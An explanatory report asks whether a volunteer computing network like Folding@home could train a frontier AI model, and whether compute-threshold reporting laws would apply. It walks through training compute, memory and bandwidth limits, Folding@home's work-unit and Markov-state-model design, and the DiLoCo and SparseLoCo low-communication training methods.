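# Could a Folding@home-style volunteer network train a frontier AI model without compute-threshold reporting?

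## The question, and what a training run needs from its hardware

Folding@home is a volunteer computing project that simulates how proteins move. Its servers send home computers small, self-contained pieces of a simulation, called work units, and the computers send back the results. At its peak in 2020, it used about 280,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the kind of chip that also trains AI models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that Folding@home was the first pool of computers to pass 10^18 operations per second.

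Companies train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, in large buildings full of GPUs that are wired together and run on one job for weeks or months. The total arithmetic in that job is the model's training compute. Several laws place duties on a developer once training compute passes a fixed amount, called a compute threshold. These duties include telling a regulator that the model exists.

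Could the Folding@home arrangement, run on the graphics cards in people's homes, train a frontier model, and would anyone have to report it? Three separate uncertainties sit inside that question:

- whether training can be divided into work units at all, given that a protein simulation and a training run are different kinds of calculation;
- whether volunteers could supply enough compute, even if the division works;
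- whether the duty to report would lapse because the machines belong to thousands of people, or would still fall on somebody and only be harder to enforce.

The answers can differ, because a network might divide the work well and still be far too small. That was roughly the situation in December 2025, when Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models of the day. Someone may also have been required to report a run even if nobody noticed it.

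### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random, so the output is noise, and training improves them in small steps. In each step, the computer runs a batch of text, already split into word fragments called tokens, through the model to predict each next token (the forward pass). It compares the predictions with the real text to compute a score called the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Then it works backwards through the function to calculate how the loss would change if each weight moved a little (the backward pass). The resulting list, with one number per weight, is the gradient. A rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch.

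A model with a single weight shows why the order matters. Suppose it predicts y = w × x, the weight w starts at 2, and the only example has x = 3 and y = 9, so the right weight is 3. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. An optimiser that moves the weight by 0.05 times the gradient, in the opposite direction, takes w to 2.9. The gradient there is −1.8, so the next step takes w to 2.99. If two computers instead both start from w = 2 and don't wait for each other, each returns a move of +0.9. Adding the moves puts w at 3.8, well past the target, while averaging them puts it at 2.9, the same place one computer would reach in a single step.

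In a real run the two computers would hold different text, so averaging their gradients reduces noise and the second machine does help. But bigger batches bring diminishing returns past what is called the critical batch size, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains. However many machines take part, the updates still have to happen one after another. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI calculates took about 235,000 updates.

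*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which training on many machines matches training on one. Every example in the batch must count once in the gradient, and all the machines must hold identical weights whenever they use them. A volunteer who switches off mid-step breaks the first condition, and one who works from an old copy of the weights breaks the second. The proof covers equivalence, so only experiments can show whether a run that violates the conditions is worse, and by how much.

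### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. There is a rule of thumb for the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from the two passes. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, adding 4. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which left out a smaller term that depends on the length of the text the model reads at once. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) still treats the rule as standard practice, but counts only the active weights in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

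INTELLECT-1 is a model that several contributors trained together over the internet. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6×10^22 FLOP. The two thresholds that recur in AI law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the lower one would have taken about 170 times as much compute, and reaching the higher one about 1,700 times as much.

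FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that pace, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training operations, and in a volunteer network it may matter as much as the number of volunteers.

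The formula does not depend on who owns the machines or where they are, so a run spread over a million home computers uses the same training compute as the same run in one data center.

### Why data centres link their chips so tightly

Many GPUs can train one model in two basic ways. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The replicas average their gradients and all make the same update, so they exchange data once per step. In model parallelism, engineers split the model into parts and give each GPU one part.

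A model can be split across GPUs in different ways. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next, so data crosses the network at every boundary between GPUs. With tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each matrix multiplication and must merge their results after every one or two multiplications. This creates so much traffic that, as Epoch AI notes, engineers use tensor parallelism only over very fast connections such as Nvidia's NVLink. Large runs combine the methods. Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, was trained with 64 replicas, each divided into 8 pipeline stages, with each stage split across 8 GPUs, for 4,096 GPUs in all.

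Even exchanging data only once per step requires a lot of bandwidth. For a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs with plain data parallelism, Mehta calculates that each GPU sends about 245 gigabytes at every step. Links inside a data centre can move that in seconds. A home connection uploading at 60 megabits per second, the speed Epoch AI takes as typical, would take about nine hours.

Kryś and colleagues give the example of a GPU that computes for four seconds and then synchronises for one, losing a fifth of its time. If synchronising takes sixty seconds over the public internet, utilisation falls to 6.25%. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI estimates about eight days per update and 5,000 years for the run. These figures all assume the naive method, with a full exchange after every batch. Newer methods let replicas train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, with some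 loss of quality, and the case for volunteer training depends heavily on them.

Bandwidth is only half of the hardware problem. The other half is memory. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, set out what a GPU has to store in ordinary mixed-precision training, where the main calculations use 16-bit numbers and the optimiser keeps more exact 32-bit ones. With Adam, a very common optimiser, it comes to 16 bytes per parameter:

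| What the GPU stores | Bytes per parameter | 10 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 20 GB | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 20 GB | 140 GB |
| Exact copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 40 GB | 280 GB |
| Adam's running average of the gradients | 4 | 40 GB | 280 GB |
| Adam's running average of their squares | 4 | 40 GB | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 160 GB | 1,120 GB |

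The total leaves out temporary buffers and activations (the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass), both of which can be large. In an example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, takes 3 GB to store and at least 24 GB to train, and the activations for a modest batch add about 60 GB. Recomputing most of the activations when needed cuts their memory use to about 8 GB but takes roughly a third more computation.

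This is why someone can run a model at home that they could never train there. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters would fill a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, leaving no working space. The *ZeRO* method spreads the 16 bytes per parameter over many GPUs. Mehta finds that with eight GPUs, the 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB on each instead of 1,120 GB, but traffic between them rises by half. Engineers in a data centre accept that trade because they have bandwidth to spare, whereas a home computer is short of both memory and bandwidth.

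### Why lawmakers count compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 now uses the same threshold.

Lawmakers would rather measure danger directly, but nobody can easily do that before a model exists. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can estimate how much compute a run will use before training starts, and can't easily reduce it without getting a weaker model. An outside party such as a cloud company can check the amount without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also rises with cost, so a threshold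 spares small firms the regulatory burden. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million.

Only some of these reasons still hold when the run moves to volunteers' machines. Whoever plans the run can still estimate its compute in advance from the number of parameters and tokens. But there is no cloud company to check the estimate, and the amount of compute no longer reflects the organizer's budget, since volunteers buy their own cards and pay for their own electricity. A group with almost no budget could in principle be responsible for a run that the law's designers expected only from rich companies.

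The link between compute and capability has also weakened. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models, and the company has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25. A volunteer network that trained a frontier model with less than 10^26 FLOP would not have to report it under a rule based only on that threshold, and neither would a company. It's doubtful that volunteers could do this, though, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a public project wouldn't have its unpublished methods.

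*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

### One company's data centres, or many people's machines

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that policy writing often confuses. In what they call distributed training, one organisation runs a single job across several of its own data centres, as Google did for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. A main reason to do this is that a single site can't always get enough electricity. News about AI training "across several sites" usually refers to this kind, which doesn't involve volunteers. In decentralised training, many parties contribute the machines, and no central entity coordinates the work.

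Training across one company's linked data centres and training over a decentralised network use the same techniques to reduce communication, but they pose different problems for a regulator. A company with five linked data centres can still be identified by its address and its very large electricity use. The main concern there is compute structuring, where a developer splits one run among several suppliers so that each part looks too small to report. With a decentralised network, there may be no one for the regulator to contact and no single place to shut the run down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that officials can see large training clusters "increasingly fragile" for both reasons.

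A Folding@home-style network fits neither definition neatly. Thousands of people own the machines, as in decentralised training, but a coordinator picks the project, hands out the work and combines the results. The coordinator matters more to the reporting question than the number of volunteers, because it could plausibly count as the developer under the law. A network could try to do without a coordinator by having its members' machines organise the run among themselves and check each other's contributions cryptographically. Several startups aim to do this, but no training protocol had fully achieved it when Kryś and colleagues surveyed the field in mid-2025.

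## Folding@home: how a simulation is divided among volunteers and put back together

Folding@home has had a coordinator from the start. Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford launched the project in October 2000, and Gregory Bowman now directs it from the University of Pennsylvania. In *Folding@home*, Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023) trace the idea of borrowing home computers to Napster, which let people share music from their own computers instead of from a central library.

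A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape and keeps moving afterwards. Its movements affect what it does in the body and where a drug could attach to it. To simulate these movements, molecular dynamics software calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, then repeats from the new positions. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2020) prepared their coronavirus proteins with time steps of 4 femtoseconds (4 × 10^-15 seconds). At that step size, simulating one microsecond of movement takes 250 million steps, and many proteins need milliseconds to fold.

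Each step of the simulation needs the result of the one before, so the calculation seems at first as hard to divide as AI training. When Folding@home began, simulating the folding of even a small protein could take thousands of years on a single computer.

### The path of one work unit

A volunteer installs a program called the client. When the client needs work, it contacts the assignment server, which takes the machine's speed into account and directs the client to a suitable work server. The work server sends a work unit, a set of files that describe the protein, the water around it and the starting state of every atom. The client also downloads a simulation core, the program that does the physics. The core is separate from the client, according to Folding@home's *Architecture*, so the scientists can change the simulation software without asking every volunteer to reinstall the client.

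The computer contacts the servers only at the beginning and end of a work unit, which can be anywhere from tens of minutes to a few days apart. A unit from a typical GPU project takes about half a day. The core periodically saves its progress to disk as a checkpoint, and Folding@home tells volunteers that a restart loses at most a few minutes of work.

When the client finishes the unit, it uploads the results and requests another unit. If the work server is down, the client can upload to a collection server, which holds the results and forwards them later. The files can be small. A client log from January 2014 that a volunteer posted in the forum thread *Not getting expected points [No passkey]* shows a 1.47-mebibyte upload that took two seconds.

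The work servers are the bottleneck because every file passes through them. Folding@home's *FAQ* for server operators warns that a server that hands out too many units will later lack the bandwidth to receive the results, and transfers will pile up. In early 2020, when volunteers joined in huge numbers, the servers were overloaded until technology companies helped the project expand into the cloud.

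### Runs, clones and generations

Every work unit has a four-number label in the form project (run, clone, generation). The unit in the 2014 log was project 9007 (run 0, clone 28, generation 37). A project is one study. Its runs start with the atoms at different positions and velocities. The clones within a run share a starting arrangement but use different random seeds, so their paths diverge. The run and clone numbers together identify a trajectory, a single continuous history of the protein, and the generation number gives the unit's place in it.

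Folding@home's *Configuration*, a manual for scientists setting up a work server, gives an example project with 930 runs of 15 clones each. That makes 13,950 trajectories, so 13,950 computers could work on the project at once. Each trajectory can continue for up to 50,000 generations.

The generations of a trajectory run one after another. The server can create generation 38 only once generation 37 has come back, because 38 begins where 37 ended. In one of the manual's examples, the server does this with a single command that moves a file, making the last saved state of the finished unit the first state of the next. It doesn't have to merge anything or wait for any other trajectory. Extra volunteers therefore let the scientists run more trajectories but can't make an individual trajectory advance faster.

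A volunteer who goes on holiday with a half-finished unit would hold up that trajectory indefinitely, so each unit has two time limits. Folding@home's *Points, stats & passkey* gives the standard formulas, in which daysPerWU is the number of days the unit takes on a reference computer:

timeout = 20 × daysPerWU + 2

deadline = max(30 × daysPerWU + 2, 10)

For a unit that takes the reference computer half a day, the timeout is 12 days and the deadline is 17. If the first volunteer hasn't returned the unit after 12 days, the server sends the same unit to a second volunteer. The first can still earn credit until day 17, when the client discards the unit. Projects can set their own limits, and the manual's 930-run example uses a timeout of 3.84 days and a deadline of 8.32.

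Suppose a trajectory has 100 generations that take half a day each, so it takes 50 days without interruptions. One lost unit can add 12 days to that trajectory, but it doesn't delay the other 13,949 trajectories.

The project also rewards speed. Volunteers earn points for the units they return, and those who return at least 80% of their units qualify for a bonus. The bonus multiplies the points by √(0.75 × deadline ÷ days taken) whenever that is more than 1. With a 17-day deadline, a unit returned after one day earns about 3.6 times the basic points, and one returned after a week earns about 1.35 times.

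Some protein calculations are much less tolerant of delay. In a method called replica exchange, several copies of a simulation run at different temperatures and periodically swap states, so one slow computer can keep the others waiting. According to Folding@home's *How do you set the deadlines for the work units?*, a method of this type works best with very tight deadlines, while some other calculations can often run without deadlines. Replica exchange is the closest thing in Folding@home to the synchronisation in AI training, and it is poorly suited to computers that join and leave the network.

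Units can also fail, for example when two atoms end up too close together or a bond bends to an impossible angle. The core then stops and reports the problem, and the server may send the unit out again in case the volunteer's computer was at fault. A 2010 test on more than 20,000 Folding@home machines detected memory errors in two-thirds of the GPUs. Even so, the project never sends one unit to two people just to compare their answers. It can skip this check because of how it uses the results.

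### From short trajectories to one answer

Pande's group first justified replacing one long simulation with thousands of short ones by treating a protein as if it had only two states, unfolded and folded, with a high energy barrier between them. An unfolded protein makes many failed attempts to cross the barrier, and each attempt is independent of the last. The attempts can therefore be simulated at the same time on different computers.

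Suppose a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average. A simulation of 0.1 microseconds has about a 1% chance of showing it fold. If volunteers run 1,000 of these simulations, about ten will show the protein folding. Ten foldings in a total of 100 microseconds gives the correct rate of one per 10 microseconds, even though each simulation covered only 0.1 microseconds.

This stops working when the protein has to cross several barriers in a row. A short simulation that starts from the unfolded state may cross the first barrier but end long before the protein reaches the second, so 1,000 short simulations can no longer replace one that is 1,000 times as long. Voelz and colleagues report that many early Folding@home studies found proteins with intermediate shapes, some of which lasted much longer than a single simulation. In 2004 Pande's group published its first papers on a method that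 could handle these shapes.

The method is the Markov state model, a map of the shapes a protein can take and the odds of moving between them. Researchers pool the snapshots from all the trajectories and group similar shapes into states. Then they pick a fixed interval, called the lag time, and count how often a protein in one state is in each of the others one lag time later.

Take an invented protein with three states (closed, half-open and open) and a lag time of 10 nanoseconds. Volunteers return 300 trajectories, each 10 nanoseconds long, with 100 starting in each state:

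| Starting state | Ended closed | Ended half-open | Ended open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Half-open | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Open | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. A closed protein has a 10% chance of being half-open 10 nanoseconds later, and a half-open one has a 10% chance of being open. No trajectory went all the way from closed to open, but a closed protein has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of being open after 20 nanoseconds.

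The same table determines the share of time the protein spends in each state over the long run. Once these shares stop changing, the protein must move from closed to half-open as often as it moves back, so 0.1 × closed = 0.2 × half-open. The closed state is therefore twice as common as half-open, and by the same reasoning half-open is twice as common as open. The shares are 4 to 2 to 1, or about 57% closed, 29% half-open and 14% open.

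It is also possible to calculate how long the protein takes to open. Let C be the average number of lag times it needs from the closed state, and H the number from the half-open state. Each equation counts one lag time and then adds the expected wait from wherever the protein has ended up:

C = 1 + 0.9C + 0.1H

H = 1 + 0.2C + 0.7H

The solution is H = 30 and C = 40, so a closed protein takes 400 nanoseconds on average to open. The researchers learned this from simulations of 10 nanoseconds each.

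Losing some results does little harm if the losses are unrelated to the protein's behaviour. If volunteers never return a tenth of the trajectories that started closed, the first row of counts will be roughly 81 and 9 instead of 90 and 10, which gives the same probabilities with slightly more noise. But if simulations crashed more often when the protein was opening, the counts would be biased.

Real models are much bigger. Zimmerman and colleagues used 3,000 states for the coronavirus spike, the protein that attaches the virus to human cells, and between 2,500 and 10,000 for the other proteins. They also added one divided by the number of states to every count, so that an unobserved movement would count as rare instead of impossible. In the toy example, the chance of jumping straight from closed to open would rise from zero to about 0.3%.

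The weak point is the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one, not on how the protein got there. If "half-open" lumps together two shapes that behave differently, the odds will be wrong however many volunteers join. Researchers have to choose the states and the lag time well, and then compare the model with experiments. Voelz and colleagues describe one such comparison in a Folding@home study of NTL9, a small protein that folds in about a millisecond. The researchers saw only a few complete foldings directly, but the slowest process in their model also took about a millisecond, close to the folding time in experiments.

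### Choosing where to start next

In the toy example, each row has its own total, so the trajectories don't have to start in any particular proportions. If ten times as many started from the open state, the estimates for that row would just become more exact. This lets researchers start new simulations wherever they most need data, a method called adaptive sampling. Without it, simulations tend to repeat the same likely movements.

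FAST, the version that Zimmerman and colleagues used, works in rounds. The researchers run a batch of simulations, build a Markov state model from the results, rank its states and start the next batch from those at the top. The ranking favours shapes closer to what the researchers are looking for, such as a wide-open spike, but also gives some weight to exploring elsewhere. Earlier methods that pursued only rarely visited states could use enormous amounts of computing on shapes the protein hardly ever takes.

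For the SARS-CoV-2 spike, the researchers ran 22 rounds of 22 simulations, each 40 nanoseconds long, for a total of 19.36 microseconds. This part ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud rather than volunteers' computers and cost about $70,000. Voelz and colleagues estimate that conventional simulations would have cost well over $3 million to capture the same movements. The researchers then used a varied set of shapes from the FAST simulations as starting points on Folding@home, where volunteers added more than a millisecond of simulation.

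The cloud stage had to stop after every round so that the researchers could combine the results and choose new starting points. The volunteers' stage produced more than fifty times as much simulated time and needed no such rounds. It showed the spike opening much further than laboratory images had suggested. Across all the proteins in the study, volunteers and cloud machines produced about 0.1 seconds of simulated time, and the researchers found more than 50 hidden pockets where drugs might bind.

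### What the 2020 record measured

Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months in 2020, as people looked for ways to help during the pandemic. Its peak speed is an estimate, because the machines varied, could switch off at any time, and contacted the servers only between work units. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the processors that took part over three days and multiplied the count for each type by an assumed speed. They counted about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores (the processing units of ordinary computer chips), which gave a total of 1.01 exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP/s, or a million teraFLOPS.

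That figure is in "x86-equivalent" operations, meaning the number of operations an ordinary PC processor would need for the same work. The difference matters because a GPU can calculate some functions in one go. Folding@home's *FLOPS* counts an exponential as 1 operation on a GPU but 20 on a PC processor, and a square root as 1 against 15. Most of the simulation consists of simpler arithmetic that counts the same on both, so the conversion roughly doubles a GPU's total. Zimmerman and colleagues give both speeds, and the rounded device counts lead to these totals:

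| Processors | Native speed each | Native total | x86-equivalent speed each | x86-equivalent total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 280,000 GPUs | 1.672 teraFLOPS | 0.47 exaFLOPS | 3.53 teraFLOPS | 0.99 exaFLOPS |
| 4.8 million CPU cores | 0.0127 teraFLOPS | 0.06 exaFLOPS | 0.0127 teraFLOPS | 0.06 exaFLOPS |
| Together | | 0.53 exaFLOPS | | 1.05 exaFLOPS |

AI training consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which count as one operation each under either system, so the native figure is the right one to compare with training compute. For the GPUs, it is 0.47 exaFLOPS, less than half the widely quoted figure. The project's statistics page showed the same gap in March 2020, when volunteers copied its figures into the forum thread *F@H OS Stats*. They recorded 473,938 native teraFLOPS and 958,011 x86-equivalent teraFLOPS, both about ten times the previous reading.

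The assumed speeds are conservative. A GTX 980, a graphics card from 2014, can reach 5 native teraFLOPS, three times what Zimmerman and colleagues assumed per GPU. If every card had been that fast, the GPUs alone would have provided 1.4 native exaFLOPS. But the method counts every processor seen during the three days as running the whole time, which makes the total too high. The project's website, which used a longer window, showed 2.43 exaFLOPS in April 2020. A longer window includes more people who have already left, so the published 1.01 exaFLOPS is the better estimate of what was running at once.

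### After the peak

The surge didn't last, and by March 2023 the network was down to about 0.03 exaFLOPS. On 31 October 2025 it stood at 12.9 native petaFLOPS (0.0129 exaFLOPS), or 24.8 petaFLOPS in x86-equivalent terms. That is about 1% of the website's 2020 high and little more than a quarter of what the statistics page showed just before the tenfold jump in March 2020. The network has therefore lost more computing power than it gained in the pandemic.

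Nobody seems to have measured why people left. In a March 2025 forum thread, *Historical TFLOPS stats*, one long-standing volunteer blamed electricity bills, which arrived about a month after the initial enthusiasm. Another estimated that 8,000 to 12,000 users had been active in recent years, counting anyone who finished at least one unit a week, and said many of them had old hardware. These are impressions from people who stayed, but the explanation about bills is plausible because volunteers pay for the electricity their graphics cards use. A months-long training run would need people to keep paying after their initial enthusiasm had faded.

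The project is still running despite cuts to US research grants. Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports that a team at Microsoft used the project's data to train a generative AI model that imitates protein simulations using a fraction of the computation. Volunteers' computers have therefore already contributed to an AI model by producing its training data.

### Why volunteers' computers suit this work

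Folding@home depends on four properties of its calculations, and ordinary AI training has at most part of one of them.

- **The jobs are independent.** One trajectory never needs another's result, so thousands can advance at their own pace. A training run is more like a single trajectory, because its updates have to happen in order.
- **The files are small.** Six numbers give an atom's position and velocity, which takes 24 bytes at 32-bit precision. The largest system in the coronavirus study had 453,348 atoms, so its complete state would fit in about 11 megabytes. The 16-bit weights of a 10-billion-parameter model take up 20 gigabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much.
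- **Late and lost results do little damage.** A simulation that comes back ten days late is still a correct simulation of that protein. A gradient that comes back ten days late was calculated for weights that the training run has since replaced.
- **The answer is a statistic over many runs.** A few missing or faulty trajectories among thousands barely change the odds in a Markov state model. Training has something similar, since losing a few examples from a batch changes the gradient only slightly, but each gradient has to be ready before the next update can begin.

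## DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1: long local training with rare synchronisation

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets copies of a model train separately for minutes or hours instead of exchanging data after every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in *DiLoCo* (2023) as a way to train one language model on groups of chips with poor connections between them. A round of DiLoCo is the closest thing to a work unit in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

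### One round, step by step

1. Every replica starts from the same copy of the weights.
2. Each replica trains alone for H inner steps on its own share of the text, using AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimiser.
3. Each replica subtracts its final weights from its starting weights. The result has one number per weight and is known as the outer gradient.
4. The coordinator, or the replicas among themselves, average the outer gradients.
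5. A second optimiser uses the average to update the shared weights. This is the outer step, and the next round starts from the new weights.

With k replicas, and θ standing for the full list of weights, round t looks like this:

Δᵢ = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k

θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ)

Here θᵢ(t) is replica i's weights after its H inner steps. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts the round at 2. Two replicas train on different text and finish at 2.9 and 3.3. Their outer gradients are −0.9 and −1.3, which average −1.1. The simplest outer step subtracts that average from the starting weight, so the shared weight moves to 3.1, halfway between the two replicas' final values.

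Douillard and colleagues got better results with an outer optimiser called Nesterov momentum, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. In its usual form, with the settings they chose, it keeps a running total m:

m(t) = 0.9 × m(t−1) + Δ

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × m(t))

If the replicas move the same way round after round, the shared weights speed up in that direction. There is little theory behind this. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, point out that the outer gradient generally isn't the gradient of any function, so the case for DiLoCo rests on experiments.

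### A DiLoCo round beside a Folding@home work unit

| | Folding@home work unit | DiLoCo round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time between contacts | About half a day for a typical GPU unit | The time H inner steps take (38 minutes in INTELLECT-1) |
| Size of the result | About 11 MB for the full state of the largest coronavirus system | 40 GB for a 10-billion-parameter model at 32 bits per weight |
| Use of the result | It becomes the start of the next unit in the same trajectory | It goes into an average with every other replica's result |
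| Late result | Still correct | Calculated from weights that the other replicas have replaced |
| Missing result | Delays one trajectory | Leaves fewer replicas in the average |
| Extra machines | More trajectories | More text per round, with diminishing returns |

The biggest difference is that DiLoCo's replicas have to merge back into one model, while Folding@home's trajectories can stay separate. Without merging, a thousand replicas would produce a thousand poorly trained models.

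Merging also makes late results a problem. Suppose the right value of the weight is 3, and a slow replica that started at 2 returns a change of +0.9 after the other replicas have already moved the shared weight to 2.99. Adding the late change in full would take the weight to 3.89. Averaging it with changes of zero from seven other replicas would take the weight to about 3.1, which is still worse than ignoring the late change.

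Missing results do less harm. When Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded half of the outer gradients and let the affected replicas continue from their own weights, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, rose by only 2.1%. They also varied the number of replicas during training, for example from four to eight or from eight to four. They found that final quality depended much more on the total compute than on when it was available, which suits a network whose members come and go.

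### What the long gaps cost

The main experiment in the 2023 paper used a model with 150 million parameters, eight replicas and 500 inner steps per round. All the runs in this comparison started from a model that had already trained for 24,000 steps:

| Training method | Compute | Time | Perplexity (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers that exchange gradients at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
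| DiLoCo with eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker that takes eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat the eight tightly linked workers while communicating 500 times less. It did worse than the single worker that used the same compute one step at a time, so it wasted part of its compute in exchange for finishing eight times sooner.

Synchronising less often made the model slightly worse. Going from 50 inner steps between synchronisations to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%, and Douillard and colleagues settled on 500 as a reasonable compromise. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters, though, and they assumed that all workers ran at the same speed.

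### The penalty for many replicas

Charles and colleagues measured more directly how splitting a run affects the loss. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, each on a fixed amount of text (usually 20 tokens per parameter) divided among one, two, four or eight replicas, with 30 inner steps per round. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

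These percentages look harmless, but loss falls so slowly with scale that even 1% is expensive to win back. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, with N for parameters and M for replicas, gives an idea of how expensive:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Going from one replica to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or about 1.024. To offset that, the model needs about 1.28 times as many parameters, and therefore 1.28 times as many tokens, so training compute rises by a factor of 1.28 squared, or about 1.6. Epoch AI interprets the same study as showing a penalty of 1.5 times.

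A volunteer network would have far more than eight replicas. For 10,000 nodes, Epoch AI "naively" extrapolates that decentralised training would need about six times as much compute as centralised training for the same performance. That figure is consistent with multiplying compute by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in replicas, since 10,000 is about 8^4.43 and 1.5^4.43 is about 6. The fitted formula gives a multiplier of nearly 9 for 10,000 replicas. Charles and colleagues stopped at eight replicas, so neither figure has experimental support at that scale.

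The true penalty could be smaller, since it shrank as the models grew. With two replicas, DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The trend is less clear with four replicas, where the penalty was 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.18% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. There were no eight-replica runs at the two largest sizes.

In 2023, Douillard and colleagues trained their 150-million-parameter model with 64 replicas. Each replica ran for as many steps as in the eight-replica run, so the total compute was eight times as large, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. Sixteen replicas did better than 64, at 14.91. A model that small may have had little left to learn, but this is the closest available test of a large network, and most of the extra machines contributed almost nothing.

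### Making the exchange smaller

Rare synchronisation reduces average traffic, but each exchange still includes a number for every weight. A home connection uploading at 60 megabits per second would need about an hour and a half to send the 40 GB for a 10-billion-parameter model. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, keeping the chips busy half the time on a model of that size requires 104.8 gigabits per second with ordinary training, 1.4 with 100 inner steps between synchronisations, and 0.5 with 300. Even 0.5 gigabits per second is more than eight times the home connection's upload speed.

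Quantisation sends each number with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts traffic by a factor of four, and going to 4 bits cuts it by eight. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits. Its software set a range based on the spread of values in each block of weights, divided that range into 256 buckets, and sent each value's bucket number. The receiving machine replaced each bucket number with the bucket's average value and added the values in full precision so that rounding errors wouldn't build up. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) used 4 bits, enough for a plus or minus sign and a rough size, and saw no drop in quality in models with up to billions of parameters.

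Sparsification sends only the largest changes. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that combines sparsification with quantisation. In the version that later trained Covenant-72B, each replica divides its outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer.

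The replica doesn't throw the rest away. It keeps a record e of what it hasn't sent, and adds 95% of that record to the next round's outer gradient before choosing again:

c = 0.95 × e + Δ

sent = quantised(largest 64 of each block of c)

new e = c − sent

A small change that keeps pointing the same way therefore grows in the record until it is big enough to send.

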